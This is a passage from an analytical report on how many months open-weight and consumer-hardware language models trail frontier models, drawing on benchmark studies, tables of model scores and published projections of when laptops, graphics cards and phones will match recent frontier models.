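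For the chat prompts, a judge model compared the local model's answer with one from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the local model succeeded if its answer won or tied. For the other queries, its answer had to match a reference answer. The paper names GPT-4o as the chat judge in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing the local models' answers with its own.

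By this standard, the best local model handled 23.2% of queries in 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B), 48.7% in 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71.3% in 2025 (gpt-oss-120B). Picking the best local model for each query raised the 2025 figure to 88.7%.

The study is named after its measure, the success rate divided by the chip's average power draw. This measure rose 5.3-fold in two years. Higher success rates account for a factor of 3.1 and lower power use for a factor of 1.7.

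The headline percentages match a simple average of the results on the four sets of questions, not shares of the million queries. The two exams therefore count for half, although they supply less than 4% of the queries. Weighted by number of queries, gpt-oss-120B would have handled about 76%.

The separate scores, in percent, are more informative:

| Model | Where it runs | Chat: wins and ties | NaturalReasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
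|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 GB laptop | 50.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | graphics card | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | graphics card | 76.1 | 69.7 | 77.9 | 56.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 128 GB laptop | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5 | data centre | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | data centre | 89.5 | 77.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 |

On the chat prompts, gpt-oss-120B scored seven points higher than GPT-5. It probably wasn't the better model, since GPT-5 led by 8 to 18 points on everything with an answer key. An answer passes the chat test if it is at least as good as a particular open-weight model's, and many everyday requests are easy enough for several models to pass. The result is good news for people with everyday requests, but it doesn't show how close a local model is to the frontier. On the other three sets, the best model for a graphics card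 was 10 to 13 points behind the best closed model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define a local model as one with at most 20 billion active parameters. This includes gpt-oss-120B, which needs a 128 GB machine, but excludes Qwen3-32B, which fits on a gaming card. The choice has a limited effect because the two models score similarly, with Qwen3-32B averaging 70% over the four sets and gpt-oss-120B 72%. The larger model's lead comes entirely from the chat set. On the other three, Qwen3-32B is about two points ahead on average.

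The definition matters more for the trend. Llama 3.1 8B takes about 5 GB at 4 bits and gpt-oss-120B takes 63 GB, so the 2024 and 2025 entries need different classes of machine. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model the same size as Llama, handled 57.5% of queries, so only about 9 of the 23 points gained between 2024 and 2025 came from progress at a fixed size. The 2023 figure may also be too low, because the paper lists Mixtral's base version, which was not trained to follow instructions.

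The 88.7% is an upper bound, because it depends on checking which models got each query right before choosing an answer. With enough models, some correct answers will be luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the share of NaturalReasoning problems that at least one local model solved, 88.3% and 63.0%. Using the lower one would reduce the overall result to about 83%.

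A real system would have to choose a model before seeing the answers. In a simulation, a router that made the right choice 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% compared with sending every query to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. It sent the queries it misjudged to the large model, so answer quality didn't drop.

These percentages show that local models became much more useful, but not how many months behind the frontier they were. The chat reference was the same 2025 model throughout, and the study doesn't include the frontier models of 2023 or 2024.

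### Fields, phones and longer tasks

The researchers also sorted the queries into 22 occupational fields. Local models together handled over 93% of queries in creative fields and about 60% in architecture and engineering. For gpt-oss-120B alone, the success rates look quite different:

| Field | Chat | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 93.4 | 90.6 | 72.8 |
| Life, physical and social science | 91.1 | 84.7 | 50.4 |
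| Architecture and engineering | 90.0 | 73.2 | 51.6 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 88.9 | 78.8 | 48.0 |
| Legal services | 87.1 | 61.5 | 43.6 |
| Arts, design and media | 84.8 | 75.5 | 36.2 |

Here local models do better on engineering than on the arts in two of the three tests. The overall figures favour the arts largely because almost all the arts queries were chat prompts, while five out of six engineering queries in the two largest sets were reasoning problems, which are harder. Local models together handled about 99% of the chat prompts in both fields. Whether a small model is good enough seems to depend more on how hard the question is than on its field.

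On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B answered 38.0% of a smaller sample of queries correctly. The same model at the same precision scored 44.5% on Apple's M4 Max chip. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the loss to the phone's compression format and its 8 GB of memory. Each query took 37 seconds on the phone and 3.5 seconds on the M4 Max. The phone drew 9.5 watts, so each query used about 350 joules, less than 1% of a 15 watt-hour battery. The paper also reports a result for the uncompressed model on the phone, which is puzzling because the model's parameters alone would fill all 8 GB of memory.

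An extension to longer tasks used 165 questions from GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, and 80 terminal tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, a large open-weight model, scored 14.2% on GAIA when compressed to run on the M4 Max and 16.4% uncompressed on data-centre chips. On the terminal tasks, it scored 37.5% compressed and 39.7% uncompressed. These differences show how much performance the model loses when compressed to run on a home machine. The extension included no closed models, so it doesn't measure the distance to the frontier.

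### Small models at work

The most relevant workplace test comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Archi* (Lugato, Lavezzo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps operators of the CMS experiment's computing systems by searching documents, old tickets and live data. Experts rated answers to 63 of the operators' own questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.16, while Qwen3.6 27B and the related 35-billion-parameter model each averaged about 3.8.

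Automated judges also rated an older frontier model, GPT-5.3. On a larger set of 213 questions, it scored 4.39 and Qwen3.6 27B scored 4.38. Lugato and colleagues say GPT-5.3 came out only about four months earlier, which is slightly shorter than the lag of 5 to 8.5 months for the same Qwen model on the Artificial Analysis index. But they didn't test any older frontier models, and the lag would be longer if one of those had done equally well.

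The assistant also suits a small model because its documents and tools supply the facts. Without them, Qwen3.6 27B scored only 3.00. Lugato and colleagues ran the model uncompressed on two data-centre chips, so a compressed copy on a gaming card would probably do slightly worse.

In a November 2026 test, a developer ran 4-bit versions of three Gemma 4 models, with about 8, 12 and 26 billion parameters, on an ordinary laptop, a 36 GB MacBook Pro. He had written down the right answers to the test's 138 checks in advance. With reasoning off, each model passed between 80 and 84 of the 87 checks that all three took. The models almost always called the right software tool and copied details from a sentence into the right fields.

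Only the smallest model took all 138 checks. It passed 107 with reasoning off and 121 with it on, but in both modes it passed at most three of the six that asked for a text-search pattern. Reasoning didn't always help. The largest model wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds without it, but only five in 14 minutes with it. Some failures were trivial, such as leaving the last letter off a function's name. A programmer would notice that as soon as the code ran, but someone who trusted the output might not. No frontier model took the same checks, so the results can't be used to measure the lag between frontier and small models.

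In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) call open models "qualitatively less useful" than frontier models for general work in theoretical physics. They cite common rules of thumb that put open models' lag at six months to a year, but give no measurements. Their paper argues for funding access to frontier models, so they have a reason to stress the difference. Their comparison also covers open models of any size, most of which are too large to run at home.

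A commenter on *How far behind are open models* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses the small model Qwen3.6 27B for programming. Qwen automates much of the boring work but needs close supervision, which helps the commenter keep understanding the code.

### How many months to add

The private benchmarks suggest adding about four months to a lag measured on public tests, but other evidence suggests the correction could be larger or smaller. In the August 2025 graphics card study, the lag was about five months longer on LMArena's user votes than on the exams, though votes also reward style. The medical results suggest adding only about two months, because smaller models lost 3 to 5 points more than larger ones when the test changed, and the pace of progress on GPQA Diamond is two points a month. Progress may be slower on medical exams, where the best models already score above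 90%, and that would make the correction larger. The CERN results give no reason to add anything.

The evidence doesn't justify adjusting the lag measured on public benchmarks for routine work, or for work where the model can look up the facts. For difficult and unfamiliar problems, it is reasonable to add two to four months. Qwen3.8 27B was four to five months behind the frontier at release, so its lag on such problems was probably six to nine months. Lags measured on private tests don't need this addition because they already include most of it.

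## Is the gap narrowing?

Open-weight models came much closer to the frontier during 2024, and small models followed within months. Since early 2025, neither lag has clearly shrunk. On the ECI, record-setting open-weight models of any size have arrived three to eight months behind the frontier, and those small enough to run on a graphics card about eight to twelve months behind. The frontier also advances more than twice as fast as it did before September 2024, so each month of lag is now a larger difference in score.

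### Open-weight models of any size

Recent estimates range from two to ten months. Raschka (2026) gives the lowest in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting 64 days between a closed model and the open one that matched it. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* warned that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months for hacking.

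| Date | Source | Measure | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 3.5 months (90% range 1.1–5.3) | average distance between the open and overall record lines since 2023; near-ties count |
| February 2026 | Lambert | judgement, with the Artificial Analysis index | about 6 months | none |
| May 2026 | CAISI | its own set of benchmarks | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier frontier models |
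| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | 4 months; 6 without near-ties | average over every day from January to May 2026 |
| May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) | time between the first closed and first open model to pass each score |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index v4.1 | 2–3.5 months | looks back from each record-setting open model |
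| July 2026 | AISI | hacking tasks | 4–7 months | finds the older closed model with similar results |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis | its own mix of agentic tests | 4.8 or 6 months | time to pass an early closed model of the era |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | press reports | up to 9 months | a forecast |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | looks back from the best open model |

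Much of this disagreement has nothing to do with the date. Several of these sources cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026, and its lag at release depends heavily on the test:

- 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index, where yaroslavvb matches it with Claude Sonnet 4.6
- 5 months on AISI's short hacking tasks, where it was level with Claude Opus 4.5
- more than 7 months on AISI's long simulated attacks, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5
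- about 8 months in CAISI's tests
- 8.6 months on the ECI, where GPT-5 was the first model to reach its score

Estimates of the gap for a single model on a single day differ by more than six months, so two estimates from different dates are weak evidence of a trend unless they use the same test and rules.

### The trend on a single scale

The data that Epoch AI accessed in September 2026 put models released since 2023 on one version of the ECI, which allows such a comparison. Each lag here is the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model to the release of the open model.

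In June 2024, the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, still fell short of the original GPT-4, so it was almost 15 months behind. Six weeks later, Llama 3.1 405B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a month old. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was six weeks behind o1. The lag grew to almost six months with R1's May update, fell to just over three with a Qwen model in July, and reached seven and a half in December. In 2026, it was about seven months for GLM-5.2 in June and between four and five for Kimi K3 in July.

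So the gap narrowed mainly in 2024. *How far behind are open models* finds much the same pattern with a different method. It measures the time between a closed model passing a score and an open model doing the same, usually at steps of five percentage points. On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

The Artificial Analysis index shows almost the opposite trend. According to yaroslavvb, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. But DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus on that index, while on the ECI it beat Claude 3 Opus by more than six points and its lag was 3.5 months. The June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index ranks models this old unreliably, so the 9.8-month peak is doubtful.

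The rise from three to four months in Epoch AI's own studies isn't good evidence that the gap is widening either. The earlier estimate averages over almost three years and has a range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. It also leaves out some strong open models that had too few test results at the time. Epoch AI warned about this in October, and a Qwen model from July 2025 later turned out to be about three points better than the best open model in that study.

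### Are open models catching up twice as fast in each era?

SemiAnalysis makes the strongest case for narrowing. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to pass the first closed model of each era on that era's benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared in March 2023, and no open model passed it until Llama 3.1 405B almost 17 months later. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, which R1's May 2025 update passed after 8.5 months. In the current, agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

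The first halving agrees with the ECI data. The second depends partly on which model open models have to match. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable in use, but GPT-5.2 did better on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With only three eras to compare, one such choice has a large effect on the trend.

The frontier also moved further during those shorter waits. SemiAnalysis calculates that the leading companies released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. At those rates, open models were about 2.4 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 3 to 3.6 in the third. When GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.2 in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had already been out for a week.

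All these lags start from public releases, so they leave out the time a company uses a model privately. SemiAnalysis notes that GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its release, and assumes a 114-day wait for Claude Fable 5. Two models are a small sample, but if they are typical, the true lag has shrunk by about three months more than release dates show.

### Hacking

AISI's result is better evidence of a real change because AISI kept the same 70 short tasks to compare models over time. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

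The seven-month figure comes from longer tests, including a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

These comparisons use closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match those jumps. In an early test, a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An open model can therefore set a record, and even shorten the backward lag, while the closed leaders' lead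 in score grows.

### Did the gap widen in November 2026?

Tom's Hardware's nine-month figure is a forecast of what might happen if chip controls and limits on distillation hold Chinese companies back. The closest the article comes to a measurement is an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That lag is within the range of the past year and a half, and GLM-5.3 wasn't the best open model by then.

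The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened between September and November, but the index also changed in that time. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, a gap of 18. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models do somewhat worse on the tests added to the index.

An earlier revision had a similar, smaller effect. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* reports a score of 51 for GLM-5.2 on v4.1, nine points below the leader, Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* uses v4.3 and lists GLM-5.2 at 39 and Claude Opus 5 at 51, a gap of 12 points. Opus 5 scores slightly below Fable 5 on the ECI, so the change of tests probably explains most of the three-point difference between the gaps.

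Raschka avoids this problem by using the Progress Index, which can compare models evaluated on different tests. He measures the gap by counting back from each open model's release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Overall, the gap has changed very little in over two years and shows no sign of suddenly widening.

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, but only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. It scored 337, 31 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The 93-day lag is relative to the older Fable 5.1, so it doesn't measure how long open models will need to catch up with Fable 5.2.

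### The step down to a graphics card

No published series follows small models from 2023 to 2026 on one measure, but Epoch AI's data are enough to build a rough one. The table lists each model with up to 40 billion parameters that set a new record for its size, except for a few early ones. The last column shows how far each one was behind the best model available that day.

| Small model | Released | ECI | First frontier model to score as high | Lag | Score gap |
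|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 months or more | 9 points |
| Phi-3-small | April 2024 | 121.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 months | 6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months | 8 points |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months | 12 points |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months | 13 points |
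| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months | 11 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (hosted version) | February 2026 | 144.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 months | 12 points |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months | 14 points |

The lag given for Yi-34B is a minimum because the data don't include the original GPT-3.5, which may have scored as high. Phi-4's three-month lag is the least reliable figure. The frontier jumped from 130.0 to 136.6 when o1-mini came out, so any small model scoring between those two numbers is matched to o1-mini's release date. If Phi-4 had scored one point less, its lag would have been almost six months. Phi models also do better on exams than in practical use.

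Averaging the lag over days reduces the effect of any single release. The average was about 18 months between the releases of Gemma 2 27B and Phi-4, and about nine months over the following 14 months. Small models therefore caught up considerably between 2024 and 2025, but the rows after that show no further progress and, if anything, a growing lag.

The growth in the lag may not be real, because the data omit some of the best small models, including QwQ-32B, Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.8 27B. If one of them was the first small model to reach a given score, omitting it makes the lag look longer than it was. The scores are also uncertain. The 90% range for gpt-oss-20b is 127.5 to 139.4, which covers about eight months of frontier progress, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o1 in December.

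Qwen3.8 27B tied with the July update of DeepSeek V4 Flash on the Artificial Analysis index, so its ECI may be close to that model's 154.4. If it is the same, Qwen3.8 27B was about eight months behind GPT-5.2 Pro when it came out, and eight points below the frontier. That would undo the gap's widening since August 2025 but wouldn't bring it to a new low.

The Artificial Analysis index also shows no strong trend, though its lags are shorter. On its release day, the best model that could run on a graphics card was six months behind the frontier in July 2025, between five and eight and a half months behind in April 2026, and four or five months behind in August. These figures come from three versions of the index, and the August figure is based on a single model. By December the lag had grown again, to between seven and nine months.

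On 3 December, the frontier was at 368 on the Progress Index, the best open model of any size was at 337, and the best small model, Nanbeige4.3-33B, was at 306. The best open model was therefore 31 points behind the closed frontier, and the best small model was another 31 points behind that. Claude Fable 5 had passed 306 by 9 June at the latest, so small models were at least 177 days behind, which is consistent with the estimate of seven to nine months.

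### When the lag is constant but the score gap grows

The formula for converting a score gap into months also works in reverse:

score gap ≈ lag in months × frontier's gain per year ÷ 12

Suppose small models are always eight months behind the frontier. If the frontier gains 6 ECI points a year, as it did with non-reasoning models, it leads by 8 × 6 ÷ 12 = 4 points. If it gains 14 points a year, as it has in the reasoning era, it leads by 8 × 14 ÷ 12 = 9.3 points. The lead in points more than doubles even though the lag is still eight months.

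The table of small models shows this happening. Gemma 2 27B was 15 months and 8 points behind, while Qwen3.6 35B-A3B was 12 months and 14 points behind. The gap narrowed by a fifth in months but grew by more than two thirds in points. The formula predicts both score gaps closely, so the two measures don't conflict.

The lag is the useful measure for someone waiting for a particular ability to reach home hardware, but the score gap matters more to someone choosing today between a subscription and a local model. That gap is wider than it was in mid-2024, though local models are now far better in absolute terms.

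### What could widen or narrow it

The memory on a graphics card hardly grows, so when frontier models get larger, models small enough to fit on the card take longer to match them. At the densing law's rate, doubling a frontier model's parameters, if it used them equally well, would add three and a half months to the time small models need to catch up.

Training compute has mattered less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than GPT-4. Later open models stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a seventh of a speculative estimate for GPT-5. Lambert says he and many other experts would have expected the richer US companies to pull further ahead. He suggests that each further gain in performance may take a multiple of the previous compute, so a large advantage in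 spending would add only a few points.

Small models sometimes get more training compute than large ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3 32B took 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 took. Memory on consumer hardware limits a dense model of this kind more than the developer's training budget does.

Since October 2025, the Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which use extra computation on each answer, have set many of the ECI records. GPT-5.5 Pro is 3.0 points ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5 in the September data, and was 1.1 points ahead in Epoch AI's May data. At 14 points a year, those leads equal one to three months of progress. A small model can also make several attempts at a question, but on a home machine the user has to wait for them. If frontier companies rely more on extra computation per answer, the lag will grow most for people with slow hardware.

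The US has tightened its chip export rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases as a result. Each month of delay adds a month to the lag unless another developer releases a comparable model. Switching to Chinese chips would be difficult. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is rated at a twenty-fifth of the low-precision speed of Nvidia's Rubin R200 and has half the memory.

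According to Raschka's figures, the best US open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Without Chinese models, the lag for open models of any size would have been almost three months longer.

The effect on small models is harder to predict. Some take little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-20b took about 6% as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a company with few chips could keep making models of that kind. But small models are also trained on the outputs of large ones, so a delay to a large open model can delay the small models that depend on it.

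**Limits on distillation.** These probably slow some large open-weight models, though nobody knows by how much, and affect small ones less directly.

**The supply of small models** may matter most for people at home, because the lag grows by a month for every month without a better one. Six companies set the eight records in the table of small models, in this order: 01.AI, Microsoft, Google, Microsoft again, Mistral AI, OpenAI and then Alibaba twice. Progress would have continued without one or two of them.

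The supply of new models looks less certain now. Google hasn't released a new Gemma series since April 2026, and Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a paid service, according to Tom's Hardware. But Inkling 2 Mini, which the US company Thinking Machines released in November, scores 20 on the current Artificial Analysis index, the same as Qwen3.8 27B. Tom's Hardware sees smaller Western companies starting to compete in this class.

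Money could decide whether the gap narrows. Lambert expects many small and mid-sized developers to retreat into niches over the coming months or years, since users adopt only a few open models. He also says companies want small models for narrow, repetitive tasks and can't find enough good ones. More of these models would be useful, but they wouldn't necessarily raise the general scores used to measure the lag.

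### Catching up, or "perpetual catch-up"?

Results from the summer of 2026 suggest that open models are catching up. scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index at release. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks its developer chose to publish, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A month later, Qwen3.8 27B, which runs on a single graphics card, scored close to much larger open models. Open models now take months to pass any given closed model, but they took well over a year to pass GPT-4.

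Lambert drew the opposite conclusion from a similar moment in February 2026. He writes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap is smaller than ever, yet the gap stays at about six months. He thinks a gap of six to nine months is most likely in the future. Open models are in "perpetual catch-up", in his view, because by the time they reach each target, the best closed models can do something more valuable. He also suspects that public benchmarks miss some of the abilities that matter most at the frontier.

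SemiAnalysis's experience partly supports him, despite its finding that open models catch up faster in each era. Its staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the firm's tests, in part because Anthropic has built better products around Fable. SemiAnalysis also describes a cycle in which a frontier company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others work out how to copy it. On that view, a small gap late in an era is a poor guide to the size of the next gap.

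The measurements since early 2025 fit Lambert's reading better, for both large and small open models. He expects programming to be an exception, with open models staying close behind. Developers have plenty of public code to train models on, and a program can check whether a model's answer works.

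## When could today's frontier models be matched on a laptop?

Consumer hardware will match Claude Fable 5, the strongest public model of June 2026, between the end of 2027 and late 2029, according to published projections. Small models could match its test scores sooner. Since mid-2025, they have taken 8 to 12 months to reach frontier scores on the ECI, and at that pace they would reach Fable 5's score between February and June 2027. Matching it at long tasks will probably take longer, and matching its recall of obscure facts much longer.

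Fable 5 is no longer the frontier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields. If the lag is the same, a laptop would match it four or five months after matching Fable 5.

### The published projections

The earliest predicted date for matching Fable 5 is the end of 2027, from an August 2026 post by Yuchen Jin quoted in Hesam (2026). Jin predicts that a gaming PC will run "Fable 5-class intelligence" at decent speed by then. In support, Jin says that a PC with an RTX 4090 ran Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens per second in 2024, and one with an RTX 5090 ran DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24 in 2026.

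Those examples show that home computers can run bigger models faster, but not how close those models are to the frontier. Much of the 12-fold gain in speed comes from the newer model's design, which uses 13 billion parameters per token instead of 70 billion. DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 150 GB in the format Jin mentions, so roughly 120 GB of it has to be stored in the PC's main memory, and few gaming PCs have that much.

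Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, sets an easier target. He expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model with benchmark scores and performance similar to or better than GLM-5.2's within roughly 18 months, by late 2027. His estimate uses the densing law, under which the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves every 3.5 months. He puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, and shrinking that to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or 17 months.

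Osman calls his forecast conservative, and it was conservative on the Artificial Analysis index. Two months after GLM-5.2 came out, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, compared with 53 for GLM-5.2.

Other projections extrapolate from past lags. The LocalLLaMA chart puts Fable 5 on high-end consumer hardware in about July 2028, which is June 2026 plus the chart's average lag of about 25 months. That average is much longer than recent lags on a graphics card.

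The blogger solresol adds up a series of delays: 4 to 8 months from the frontier to open weights, 10 to 20 more to a consumer graphics card, and another 12 to an ordinary office desktop. On this estimate, a consumer card could run a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2028 or perhaps 2029, and office desktops could run the equal of Fable 5 in late 2029. The estimated delay between open weights and a graphics card looks too long if capability is measured by test scores, because that step took six months at o1's level on the Artificial Analysis index. solresol admits to a terrible forecasting record and a habit of being too cautious.

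In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder projects that in early 2029 a MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory will be able to run a model that matches Fable 5's benchmark scores. He expects equal performance in real use 6 to 12 months later. He extrapolates from the progress of frontier, open-weight and laptop-sized models on the Artificial Analysis index, and assumes that open models are about four months behind the frontier.

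Pateder assumes that laptops won't improve, which he considers conservative. But the memory shortage may push ordinary laptops back to 8 GB, which would make his assumption too optimistic.

| Projection | Target | Device | Date | Method | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | Fable 5 | gaming PC | end of 2027 | two examples | same class of intelligence, at decent speed |
| Osman | GLM-5.2 | one RTX 5090 | late 2027 | densing law | similar or better benchmark scores and performance |
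| LocalLLaMA chart | Fable 5 | high-end consumer hardware | about July 2028 | average past lag | – |
| solresol | Mythos | consumer graphics card | 2028, perhaps 2029 | sum of estimated lags | similar features; equal dependability comes later |
| Pateder | Fable 5 | 16 GB laptop | early 2029 | trends on an index | benchmark scores |
| solresol | Fable 5 | office desktop | late 2029 | sum of estimated lags | equivalent tools |

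### A worked projection

Fable 5's size is secret, so a calculation based on parameters needs a stand-in. Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). It scored about 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, roughly the same as Fable 5. Shrinking it to 27 billion parameters, a size that fits on a 24 GB card, takes

log₂(2,800 ÷ 27) = 6.7 halvings

6.7 × 3.5 months = 23 months

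which points to mid-2028.

The 3.5-month halving time comes from models released up to April 2025, and the rate could be slower from now on. In a presentation for OpenBMB, the group behind the MiniCPM models, Miao points out that a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The parameter count therefore halved 6.2 times in about 44 months, or once every 7 months. At this rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would need 47 months to match Kimi K3, which moves the date to mid-2030.

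The same calculation works for other devices, using the largest model each can hold at 4 bits per parameter:

| Device | Largest model (parameters) | Halvings | Date at 3.5 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB laptop | 155 billion | 4.2 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 32 GB graphics card | 45 billion | 6.0 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 16 GB laptop | 16 billion | 7.5 | September 2028 | November 2030 |
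| Flagship phone | 9 billion | 8.3 | December 2028 | May 2031 |

Tunguz is more optimistic, and expects phones to run the frontier models of April 2026 before their owners replace them. He calculates that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o's score on HumanEval fell 450-fold in 23 months, from 1.8 trillion to 4 billion. That is one halving every 2.6 months. But the 1.8 trillion figure is an estimate for GPT-4, not GPT-4o, and HumanEval is too easy a test.

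The estimate depends as much on the starting point as on the halving time. It assumes that Kimi K3 uses its parameters as well as the best small models do, but large models often don't. Qwen3.8 27B already scores about as well as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters by most counts. If Qwen counts as a 753-billion-parameter model, only log₂(2,800 ÷ 753) = 1.9 halvings remain. Counting from Qwen's release in August 2026, a model of its size would then match Kimi K3 in March 2027 at the faster rate and in September 2027 at the slower one.

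Those dates are close to the estimate from recent ECI lags, and about 9 to 15 months earlier than mid-2028. But they depend on one index, and Qwen may be weaker in practice than its score suggests. Small models have also improved only slightly since August, so March 2027 looks early.

### What the projections leave out

The projection based on halvings depends on the assumed size of Fable 5, a closed model. If it had 10 trillion parameters, reaching 27 billion would take 8.5 halvings instead of 6.7, and at 3.5 months each the date would be December 2028. Projections based on lags don't depend on model size, but they assume that future frontier models will be no harder to shrink than past ones.

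The formula in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* predicts that a typical model of Kimi K3's size would score about 79 on obscure facts and a typical 27-billion-parameter model about 47. Small models in that study gained 1.6 points a year. Closing the gap would take 20 years at that pace, and eight even at the fastest rate in the study's range.

Andrew Chen, an investor, speculates that the irreducible core of human knowledge might compress to tens of gigabytes and perhaps fit on a gaming card. Even if he is right about the size, a language model would need more space to store the same facts. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 30 GB of facts would need 120 billion parameters, which take up at least 60 GB at 4 bits each. That would fit on a 128 GB laptop but not on any gaming card.

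**Long tasks.** By May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's release, no small model had matched it at long-horizon planning, and Fable 5 is much stronger than GPT-5. Pateder's extra 6 to 12 months is a reasonable allowance for this lag, but it is a guess. A date based on model size also doesn't guarantee that a home machine could finish a long task in a practical amount of time.

A model that fits on an RTX 5090 is of little use to someone who can't afford the card, which costs close to $7,000. A model that needs as much main memory as Jin's gaming PC has is also of little use to someone who can't afford that memory.

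Halving the number of parameters needed to reach a given score helps home users only if a developer trains the smaller model and publishes its weights. If the companies that make the best small models kept them private, as Alibaba does with its larger Qwen 4 model, every date here would be later.

### How earlier projections turned out

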